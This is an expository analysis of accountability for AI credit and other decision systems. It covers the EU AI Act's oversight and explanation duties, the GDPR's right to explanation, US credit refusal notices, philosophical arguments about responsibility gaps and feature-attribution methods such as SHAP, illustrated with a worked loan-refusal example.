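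The lack of standards does not fully justify waiting to comply. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), presented to national delegations while the amendment was still a proposal, officials stressed that harmonised standards are voluntary and that providers can comply without them. They also promised interim guidelines. Still, a provider that designs its own logging scheme now risks having a regulator later judge it inadequate.

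### The person who can say no

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while the systems are in use. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, the overseer must be able to monitor the system for anomalies and understand its outputs well enough not to rely on them too much. The article also requires that overseers be able to override an output or stop the system. The provider builds in these capabilities, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to use them.

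At the bank, this means that a loan officer sees the estimate of 0.60 and may grant the loan anyway, and that someone has the power to suspend the model. For a credit system, these articles do not expressly require a record of who these people are or what they decided in a particular case, although Article 12 requires such a record for biometric systems.

In practice a bank will need such a record to prove that it complied. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. It argues that real evidence names the reviewer, states which decisions that person may take, what triggers an intervention and where problems go next, and records what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is good advice, and it goes further than the text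 of the law.

The requirement that overseers understand the outputs is harder to meet. The officer's screen might highlight two factors beside the 0.60, but the Act sets no test of whether the highlighting accurately reflects the model.

### Does the right to an explanation apply yet?

Most of these duties are owed to regulators, but Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system in decisions about them. Article 86 gives those people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on output from nearly any Annex III system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

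This right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, along with the Act in general. The European Parliament and Council postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which deals with high-risk systems, and the right is in Article 86, in Chapter IX. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the first of the postponed sections. Until Article 6 applies, no system legally counts as high-risk, so nobody can use the right.

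The European Commission reached the same conclusion about its own proposal in a December 2025 presentation, where it told delegations that Article 86 "may already apply" but has no practical effect because no one is yet subject to it. The adopted amendment fixed the dates more firmly than the proposal did but postponed the same three sections, so the reasoning still holds. Annex III itself is not postponed, so a lawyer could argue that Article 86 already covers the systems "listed in Annex III". This argument seems weak because the article says "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6 gives the annex its legal effect. The Court of Justice could decide otherwise, but as the text stands, a refused applicant cannot rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027.

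Article 111 of the EU AI Act exempts older systems from almost the whole Act, apparently including the right to an explanation in Article 86. An applicant whom a bank refuses in 2029, using a model it has not significantly changed since 2026, may therefore have no right to an explanation under the Act.

Where the right applies, it requires fairly little. The bank could tell the applicant that its model estimated her risk of default, that an officer reviewed the estimate and refused the loan because it was above 0.40, and that her low income and short job history were the main elements of the decision. It would not have to describe the training data or show that neither factor alone would have led to refusal. The penalty for refusing to explain is also uncertain, because the Act's list of duties that carry the €15 million fine includes Article 26 but not Article 86. Each country therefore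 decides what happens to a bank that refuses.

### The older right in data protection law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

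For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision. The Court of Justice settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result, and it refused to tell her, partly citing trade secrets.

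The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) quotes the ruling as requiring the explanation in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the process would be enough, because neither would be intelligible. It suggested that one way to comply could be to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

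This suggestion suits the refused loan. The bank could write that with a longer job history the applicant's estimate would have been 0.20, and she would have got the loan. That statement is short, true of the model and easy to follow. If her job history is longer than the payroll database shows, she would also know exactly what to dispute. The statement may be enough for her to contest the decision, which was the Court's concern, but it does not explain why the model learned to count the combination so heavily against her. With a hundred inputs there would be many such statements, and the bank would have to choose which to give her.

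The Court held that a company cannot refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret, and that national law cannot exclude access in general whenever a trade secret is at stake. However, the applicant does not automatically get everything. The company must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the applicant may see. This procedure addresses secrecy, but it does not make a large model easier to understand.

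The main limit of the GDPR right is that it covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. If the loan officer considers the case and decides for herself, the refusal is not solely automated. The Court narrowed this exception in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding. So a bank whose officers nearly always follow the model cannot avoid the rule by having them confirm each result.

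Article 86 is partly meant for the remaining cases, where a person decides with the help of AI. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, interprets this to mean that the GDPR takes precedence. So an applicant refused automatically would rely on the GDPR, while one refused by an officer with real discretion would need Article 86.

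BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, wants the Court's reading of "meaningful" to apply to Article 86 as well. It argues that an explanation should let people work out whether a company has broken the law, for example by using biased data or failing to validate the system. This argument has some support, because the Court interpreted the GDPR right by asking what the person needed it for, and the two laws use similar words. But "the main elements of the decision" would be an odd way to describe the quality of a training set, and the bank may not know whether the data were biased. BEUC itself asks for official guidelines to establish its reading, and for new legislation if the guidelines fail.

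### American notices for refused credit

The United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before learned credit models were common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify a refused applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. These requirements apply whether a person, a written rule or a learned model made the decision. A lender cannot give failure to reach the required score as the reason. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

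In several ways this is better for the applicant than European law. She doesn't need to know that a model was involved or find out which of two laws applies. Lenders must also keep the records for 25 months, while the AI Act's minimum is six. If the refusal relied on a report from a consumer reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency, and she can then dispute errors in her file. If the payroll database in the example belonged to such an agency, she would get the wrong starting date corrected this way.

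The reasons can be very brief. The bank could list only "income" and "length of employment", because the commentary does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It does require the reasons to be the factors the lender actually scored, which is harder to ensure with a learned model than it looks.

The commentary suggests ways to pick the principal reasons, such as finding the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for other applicants. This assumes that each factor has its own score, as in a traditional points system. In the example it does not, and the answer depends on where one starts:

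| Change | Effect on the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Give an ordinary applicant a low income | Rises from 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Give an ordinary applicant a short job history | Stays at 0.10 |
| Give the refused applicant an ordinary income | Falls from 0.60 to 0.10 |
| Give the refused applicant a longer job history | Falls from 0.60 to 0.20 |

If the bank starts its calculation from the ordinary applicant, job history has no effect, and the notice might give income as the only reason. If it starts from the refused applicant, changing job history alone would have changed the outcome. Both calculations are correct, and the commentary does not require a particular method. But an applicant whose job history is wrong in the database needs a notice based on the second calculation, because one based on the first would lead her to check her income instead.

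### The bank owes the explanation, but the provider has the evidence

All these laws work best when one organisation builds the model, runs it and makes the decision. A bank that develops its own credit model is both provider and deployer under the AI Act, and has everything it might need to comply. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* was also a favourable case, because the company that owed the explanation had calculated the score itself.

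If the bank instead buys a model and runs it on its own applicants, it decides how to use their data, so it must give them the explanation required by the GDPR. As the deployer, it would also have to give the one required by Article 86. The bank has the application, the output of 0.60 and the threshold, but the provider has the training data, labelling rules, test results and reasons for the design. If an applicant asks why a low income and a short job history together count so heavily against them, the bank may not know.

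Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to give deployers, such as the bank, instructions that let them interpret the system's output and, where relevant, information that helps explain it. But the full technical documentation goes to the authorities, and the bank has no general right to see it. The bank can ask for access in its contract, which is easier for a large bank than for a small lender buying a standard product.

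The logs can also be split between organisations. Articles 19 and 26 each apply only to logs under the organisation's control. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the bank may have a record of the refusal while the provider has a record of the model version that produced it, and neither article requires anyone to combine them. With a system like Ojewale and colleagues' mortgage chatbot, the outside company that supplies the language model may also hold the only record of changes to that model.

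Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council added fines for breaching this duty. This should help the provider get evidence from its suppliers, but it does nothing for a bank that is only a deployer.

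Public authorities can obtain more from the provider than the bank can. Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator under the Act, which can demand the documentation from the provider. Under the amended Article 77, the regulator must also pass the documents on to bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, when they need them for their work. BEUC therefore recommends that consumers first ask the deployer for an explanation and then complain if the answer suggests a breach. But the deployer here is the bank, which may know too little for its answer to reveal that anything was wrong.

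## Arguments about responsibility and understanding

All these laws assume that some person or organisation can answer for what a learned system does. Some philosophers argue that for certain harms nobody can, however good the records are. This dispute affects how useful an authority record is. A separate dispute, mainly among computer scientists and lawyers, is about whether anyone needs to understand how a system arrived at its output. It affects whether a law should demand an explanation of the computation.

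### Barriers older than machine learning

In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. So many people help build a system that it is hard to tell who caused a fault, which she called the problem of "many hands". Developers treat bugs as an unavoidable part of software. People blame the computer and then look less hard for a human at fault. And software companies use licence terms to keep ownership of their products while refusing liability for them.

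Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues argue that learned systems make these barriers worse. One team may decide what a model should predict, another train many versions and pick the best, and a third monitor it in use. Any of them may rely on a ready-made model from a different company.

The excuse about bugs has also become more plausible. In 1996 it was sometimes an obvious ploy, but learned models make errors even when everyone has done their job well. Engineers tend to distrust a model that is 100% accurate, because it has probably fitted its training data too closely and will do badly on new cases. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. As long as it performs as promised, its developers can say that any wrong diagnosis is one of the expected 6%.

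These barriers make a responsible person hard to find or easy to excuse, but such a person may still exist. A development record that names who took each step would help when many people worked on a system, and legislation can override licence terms. The expected 6% error rate is a harder problem, because even perfect records may not show whether anyone could have prevented a particular wrong diagnosis.

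### The responsibility gap

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with learning machines there is sometimes nobody to find. Normally, he says, a machine's operating manual divides responsibility between its manufacturer and its user. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down their house while using a candle in the ordinary way, they are responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user would expect that. Matthias thinks learning machines fit neither case:

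1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict or control what it does.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The operator gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the system had been changing its own parameters since installation. Such a system learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are part of how it works rather than manufacturing flaws. Matthias also thinks the responsibility gap will grow, because people will not give up these machines when nothing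 simpler can do the same work.

The claim about lost control is strongest for systems like this lift, which keep learning while in use. The bank's credit model stays fixed between refits. Before using it, the bank can enter any combination of facts and see the estimate, so it could have discovered the 0.60 before any applicant did. Matthias would reply that testing is the only way to find out what a neural network has learned, and that no set of tests covers everything. That is true, but a bank that can test its model for months before launch has far more control than the lift's manufacturer.

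The claim that responsibility requires control is also open to challenge, because it depends on what must be controlled. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate risks. It injures bystanders. She could not have predicted this accident or controlled the vehicle once it had left, but she is clearly to blame, because she should have tried to find and reduce the danger. Her control over the decision to release the vehicle is enough to make her responsible.

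Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote. He accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". A victim who wants someone to answer for the harm may care about that point most.

If Königs is right, a gap can arise only where everyone took proper care and meant no harm. He does not rule such cases out, but he challenges those who believe in the gap to describe them. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that no gap remains, because either the harm is blameless or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, similarly argues that it is a mistake to demand someone to blame when no human is at fault and the machine is not a suitable target for blame.

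Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. He says that if a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. But NASA chose that risk and suffered the loss itself. When a bank chooses a credit model, applicants suffer from the model's mistakes, so it is more important to decide how much care the bank must take.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller propose that the tolerated rate of failure should be as low as technologically feasible. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that we accept this. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) answer that nobody yet knows whether AI can have standards of reasonable care like those for bridges, so the comparison assumes what it should prove. They also object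 to letting engineers decide what is feasible. Courts in medical negligence cases have become less willing to let doctors alone define good practice, because a profession's opinion can favour its own members.

### Does a gap matter?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can legitimately escape blame will have less reason to prevent harm. Königs thinks this is confused, since careless people cannot legitimately escape blame. It may also be fair to make a company pay compensation when nobody deserves blame. Königs concludes that any gaps that exist are fairly harmless. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. The dispute seems to be mostly about words, because Königs could call the same cases "blameless accidents" without changing his argument.

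In practice, blame deters carelessness only if someone can discover that carelessness. Suppose the bank never checked how many past borrowers had both a low income and a short job history. By Königs's standard it may well be at fault, but without a development record no outsider could show this, and the bank would look as blameless as a careful one. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones. Whatever the terminology, it helps to separate harms for which nobody is at fault from harms for which somebody is at fault but nobody can prove it. Records can help show who is at fault in the second case, but they can't put anyone at fault in the first.

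Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has treated four different responsibility gaps as one. The table simplifies their definitions and examples, and its last column adds what would help most in each case.

| Gap | Who is missing | Example | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Development and authority records, if anyone was careless |
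| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own reasons | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why she made an AI-assisted diagnosis | An explanation of the computation, and training for the doctor |
| Public accountability | An official who can justify a decision to the public | A government that relies on a private company's system | All the records, and a contract that gives access to them |
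| Active responsibility | Someone who takes care beforehand | A manager who thinks only about a product's technical benefits | An authority record that gives a named person the duty |

The gap in moral accountability is the only one that depends mainly on explaining the computation. In public bodies, much of the trouble is organisational. Caseworkers who met citizens used to have discretion over benefits, but digital systems have moved much of it to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and rarely have to face the public.

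Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainable AI is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps. An explanation that a few experts produce long after an accident does not show that anyone could have foreseen the accident. And a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon and kills civilians is culpable even if nobody can explain why the weapon selected that target.

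They are also cautious about purely legal remedies, such as compensating victims without proof of fault or making AI systems legal persons. Compensation helps victims, but a rich company can treat it as a running cost. Liability also usually requires provable harm, so it does not cover risky conduct that happens to hurt nobody.

### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps when we face tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and any decision violates one of them. For example, a doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients cannot meet her obligations to both.

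People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that the answer was obvious, by handing the decision to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Handing it over usually just moves the distress to another person. Facebook's moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so letting it decide could spare everyone, but only if people don't then look for a human to blame.

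The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a choice lose none of their responsibility for the outcome, even if others come to share it. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget between treatments, he thinks they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing to delegate can be entirely justified even when every possible division of the money wrongs somebody. He also thinks it is often unfair to blame people for tragic choices.

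This is a reasonable argument about ventilators, but it applies to few of the cases that traceability laws are meant to cover. The refused loan does not involve a tragic choice, since the bank can treat the applicant properly by getting her job history right. Danaher also supports delegation only where people have good reason to think that the system is reliable and weighs the competing considerations. Showing this requires a record of how the system was developed, so even a hospital that welcomed the responsibility gap would have to keep one.

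### Tracing as a design rule

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a remedy called "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. They use Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's 2018 version, which has two conditions. The first, "tracking", means that the whole system, including the people and organisation around the software, responds to the relevant human reasons. If a bank wants to lend to reliable people who have just changed jobs, either the model or the loan officer has to take that into account.

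"Tracing" means that for each relevant action of the system there is at least one person, somewhere in its design, development or use, who

- knows enough about what the system can and cannot do, and
- understands that others may rightly hold them to account for it, and has the capacity to live up to that role.

A team can use tracing as a design rule because it can check both requirements before launch. The bank would list the system's important actions, such as refusing a loan or replacing a version of the model, and look for a suitable person for each. Suppose the loan officer can override a refusal but does not know that the training data contained only eleven borrowers like the applicant, while the head of modelling knows this but has no say over loans. The refusal then fails the test. The bank could fix this by telling officers where the model is weak, by giving the head of modelling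 a veto, or by not using the model for such applicants.

A system can be under meaningful human control without anyone steering every output. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a self-driving car could qualify without a supervisor if it kept to a dedicated lane with signs it could read. A system that reprograms itself might not qualify, because nobody could show that it still responded to the right reasons. The theory therefore implies that the systems in some of Matthias's hardest cases should not be built. Its main weakness is that it leaves "enough" understanding open to judgment, so a bank that decides for itself how much its staff need to know will be tempted to set the level low.

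It is easy to neglect the requirement that the person be able to fulfil the role. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Danaher cites her warning that this can happen to users of automated vehicles, who typically have no say in the design. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an Uber car that ran over a pedestrian while driving itself, after a technical failure in its sensing system. They criticise the legal process that followed for relying on too narrow an idea of control, which directed attention to the operator on board.

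An authority record can make this worse. If a loan officer has to confirm two hundred refusals a day, the log will show her name beside each one, and she will look responsible for them all. To be fair to her, the record would also have to show what the bank had told her about the model, how long she had for each case, and what would have happened if she had declined to confirm a refusal.

### Kroll's case against explaining every output

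Tracing requires someone who knows a system's capabilities and limits, but that person may not need to know how the model computes its outputs. Kroll argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that calling a system inscrutable is a category error. Somebody chose to use the system and must have believed it was suitable for some purpose. We can question that person's reasons even if we cannot interpret the system's parameters.

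One way to understand a system is through its purpose and design. An investigator can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected, and why. Aviation engineers begin with properties that must always hold. For example, a pilot's control must always move the right surface of the aircraft, so engineers fit several actuators (the devices that move the surface) in case one fails. In safety-critical fields, engineers also write an "assurance case", a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended.

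The other way is to measure what the system does by comparing inputs, outputs and real outcomes. This is necessary because outsiders often cannot get the design documents, and designers cannot foresee everything. Journalists at ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail decisions, and found a racial disparity in its errors without seeing inside the model.

Kroll calls it malpractice when the people in charge of a system deploy it without adequate grounds for thinking that it works. The comparison is with medicine, where doctors cannot foresee every outcome but must still meet a standard of care. A mistake counts as malpractice only if it led to harm that more responsible behaviour would have avoided. This fits well with Königs's negligent engineer and answers much of Matthias's argument, since not knowing how a system would behave is a poor excuse for someone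 who could have found out by testing it.

Matthias had already rejected part of this answer. He says that even if 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their optimum, errors can still happen, so the figure does not settle who is responsible for one. Under Kroll's standard, evidence of thorough testing can show that the manufacturer did what it should have done, but it does not explain why the lift failed to come for the executive. The standard is also incomplete, because what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour was a question Kroll described in 2018 as "almost entirely unexplored". Until courts or professional bodies answer it, the charge of malpractice is hard to apply.

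Kroll thinks explaining each output is the wrong goal. An explanation usually describes how the mechanism worked, but not whether it was sensible to use it. A system can explain a wrong output as plausibly as a right one, and people already tend to trust answers from machines. Explaining decisions one at a time also will not reveal that a model treats some group badly.

These are good reasons for a regulator to ask about validation first, but they are less convincing from the applicant's point of view. Kroll accepts that people should be able to review the inputs and outputs of their own cases and correct mistakes, which would let her fix a wrong starting date. But if her data are correct and the model is wrong about people like her, the bank's tests could easily miss such a small group. If an explanation showed that the combination caused the refusal, the bank would know exactly which group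 to test. Explanations can therefore improve the validation that Kroll wants, and he accepts that the two can support each other.

### Readable models and rules that make no sense

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, also regards opacity as a choice, but she would have organisations choose interpretable models from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions...* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output, cannot be entirely faithful to the model, because an explanation that agreed with the model in every case would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary.

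Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data such as tables of income and job history. One of her examples, a list of three if-then rules using only age, sex and number of previous offences, predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

The refused loan is an ideal case for her argument, since the three-line rule gives the same estimates as the learned model, so the bank gains nothing from the more complicated one. Real credit data support her less clearly. Large collections of decision trees beat logistic regression by 3 to 5 points in the benchmark, which is some evidence against her, but logistic regression is only one kind of readable model.

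Rudin's argument suggests that legislators could require anyone who wants to use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision to first report how well a readable one performs. This requirement would be much less useful for images or free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself and a short list of rules rarely works.

People may not find even a readable model satisfying. A loan officer can read "low income and short job history: 0.60" and have no idea why the two together are so much worse than either alone. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish inscrutable rules, which nobody can follow, from nonintuitive rules, which people can follow but which make no sense to them. People usually judge whether a rule is fair by whether it makes sense, but this doesn't work when a statistical pattern matches nothing they know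 about the world. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document the choices behind a model so that others can judge whether its rules are justified.

They and Kroll both favour the development record, which would help in the example by showing that the 0.60 is based on eleven borrowers. If it were based on eleven thousand, and the pattern had held every year, the bank would have strong evidence for the rule but still no reason to give the applicant. Kroll would prefer models that capture causes, so he would reject one that judges borrowers by their clothes. Applied strictly, his test would also exclude real patterns that nobody has explained. It would be easy to cheat, because people are good at inventing causes for patterns they have already seen. Better documentation will not settle whether it is fair for a bank to refuse someone for no intelligible reason.

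### Do machines face a stricter standard than people?

John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that many demands for explainable AI set a standard that no human decision-maker meets. A loan officer explains a refusal by giving reasons, such as the applicant's low income and new job. She is not expected to describe what happened in her brain, and people's accounts of their own decisions are often unreliable. Zerilli and colleagues think everyday explanations like hers should generally be enough for machines too. Kroll similarly observes that we accept justifications from people that may have nothing to do with how they reached their decisions.

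The comparison is a good reply to anyone who wants to see every parameter. It does not show that a model and an officer should face the same standard in general, because they differ in ways that matter to an applicant. The officer can answer follow-up questions and can lose her job. If she misjudges some group of applicants, her colleagues may not, whereas a model used throughout the bank makes the same mistake every time.

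In other respects the model is easier to examine. The bank can change one fact and run the case again, which is impossible with an officer who remembers the applicant. Kroll argues that engineers can make any computer system reproducible, even one that uses randomness, and that failing to do so where it matters is another form of malpractice. It therefore seems fair to require more testing of a machine than of a person. A model's explanation also needs a check that the officer's does not. By giving reasons, she at least commits herself to treating the next similar applicant the same way, but if a separate program generates the model's reasons, the model may treat that applicant quite differently.

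### Systems with no single purpose

Kroll's examples include credit scoring, advertising and bail, where each system has a fairly definite purpose. His argument relies on this, because checking that a system is fit for its purpose requires knowing the purpose. The same general-purpose language model may write a poem, summarise a contract and advise on a mortgage, and its provider cannot have validated it for every such use.

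Cooper and colleagues point out that developers design ready-made models for many uses, while other organisations apply them to specific ones, and that the mismatch can cause harm. They think a developer that was vague about the intended use may share the blame. They regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, not an absolute limit on what anyone can know.

Kroll's argument still works if we apply it to the organisation that chooses the specific use. The imaginary bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage had decided that a language model was fit to advise its customers. It should be able to say how it tested the advice, on which kinds of customers, and who judged the results. If it cannot, the charge of malpractice fits, even though the bank did not build the model and nobody fully understands it.

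But the bank is in a weaker position than a lender with its own credit model. The provider has most of the design documents, so the bank has to rely on measured behaviour. Customers can type anything, so the bank's tests cover only a small sample of the inputs the chatbot will receive. If the provider changes the model, the test results describe a system that is no longer running.

The argument is least helpful when a provider offers the public an assistant for any use. The user, who knows least about the assistant, may be the only person who decides that it is suitable for a particular task. Kroll calls it irresponsible to apply learning methods to data without considering what the resulting system is for. Taken literally, this would make building any general-purpose model malpractice, which seems too strong, since a spreadsheet has no single purpose either.

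A better way to extend his view is to start, as the aviation engineers do, by asking which properties must hold whatever the task. One might be that the assistant never reveals one user's data to another. A provider can state such properties in advance, and outsiders can look for violations. But to show that these properties hold, the provider of a large language model has to rely much more on tests than an aircraft manufacturer does, and it cannot test every possible input. The manufacturer can argue from the design that a control surface will move even if one actuator fails.

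## Experiments on explaining model outputs

A company that cannot explain an output from its model's design may still be able to extract an explanation from the finished model. It can score each input by its influence on the output, or trace the computation inside the network. With a language model, it can also read the reasoning that the model writes before answering. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly by checking whether the explanation accurately describes the model. Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps the person who receives it.

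### Dividing an estimate between its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input, or "feature", a number for its contribution to the output. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from a joint effort among its participants. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted these values to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP.

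The calculation starts from a comparison case, here the ordinary applicant with an estimated risk of 0.10. It switches the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values and records how far the estimate moves at each step. The steps depend on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. With two inputs there are only two orders:

| Order | Effect of low income | Effect of short job history |
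| --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | 0.10 (from 0.10 to 0.20) | 0.40 (from 0.20 to 0.60) |
| Job history first | 0.50 (from 0.10 to 0.60) | 0 (stays at 0.10) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The averages add up to 0.50, exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.60. For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison values. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With thirty inputs, the sum would require over a billion values of v(S), so software usually estimates it from a sample.

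A longer job history alone would lower the applicant's estimate to 0.20, which is low enough for the loan, and a higher income alone would also be enough. But the Shapley calculation splits the effect of the combination between the two inputs, so she cannot learn from it what she has to change. Seeing that job history contributed 0.20, she could easily conclude that a longer one would lower her estimate only to 0.40, which the bank would still refuse.

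A second bank makes the problem plainer. Suppose its model simply adds 0.30 for a low income and 0.20 for a short job history:

| Applicant | First bank | Second bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Low income only | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Short job history only | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shapley values for "both" | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.30 and 0.20 |

Both banks refuse the applicant and give her the same explanation. If she proves that her job history is longer than the database shows, only the first bank lends to her.

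Like the reasons in an American refusal notice, the numbers depend on the starting point. If the first bank compares her with someone who has only a low income, income gets 0 and job history gets 0.40. SHAP usually averages over a sample of the training data instead of using one person, but then the explanation depends on who is in the sample. A bank could change an applicant's explanation without changing the model or her data.

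### Saying what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation answers the applicant's question more directly. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this method in 2017 for explaining automated decisions without looking inside the model. The bank looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that brings the estimate below 0.40. In the example, either a longer job history or a higher income would be enough. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of statement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

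Finding the smallest change that would reverse a bank's decision requires someone to define "smallest", because the data don't determine whether another year in a job is a bigger change than another €3,000 of income. Advice based on that change can also go out of date, because the bank may refit the model while an applicant spends a year building up her job history.

Counterfactuals have a large advantage for checking compliance because a regulator can test them directly, by entering the changed facts into the model and seeing whether the estimate falls to 0.20. A Shapley value of 0.30 can't be tested this way. Recomputing it would show only that the bank did the arithmetic correctly, which both banks above did.

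### Tests of attribution methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that what happened with the two banks can happen with any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the comparison cases. It is linear if it credits each input with only its own effect whenever the model just adds up separate effects. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a path from the comparison case to the actual one.

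Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who sees only the attribution and must decide between two claims about the model, such as whether raising an input slightly raises or lowers the output. They score the user on sensitivity (the chance of being right when one claim holds) and specificity (the chance of being right when the other holds), each measured on the model where the user does worst. Under the theorem, the two scores can never add up to more than 1, which is the total a coin toss would give.

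The proof relies on completeness, which makes the attribution depend partly on how the model treats comparison cases that may be nothing like the applicant. Changing the model far from her case, while leaving it the same near her, can therefore produce any attribution. So for every model whose output rises with an input, there is another with the same attribution whose output falls with that input.

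This worst-case result applies only when the inputs can take many values, so it covers income in euros but not the yes-or-no version in the example. The model must also be flexible enough to fit nonlinear relationships, as neural networks are. For a plain linear model, most attribution methods give the right answer. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found errors in much less extreme cases. For a family of very simple curves with one input, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average.

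They then tested whether attribution methods work better on real data than the theory suggests. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they computed attributions, used them to predict the effect of changing an input, and then changed the input to check the prediction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the case, such as its slope there, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. A user could not have known beforehand which method would work.

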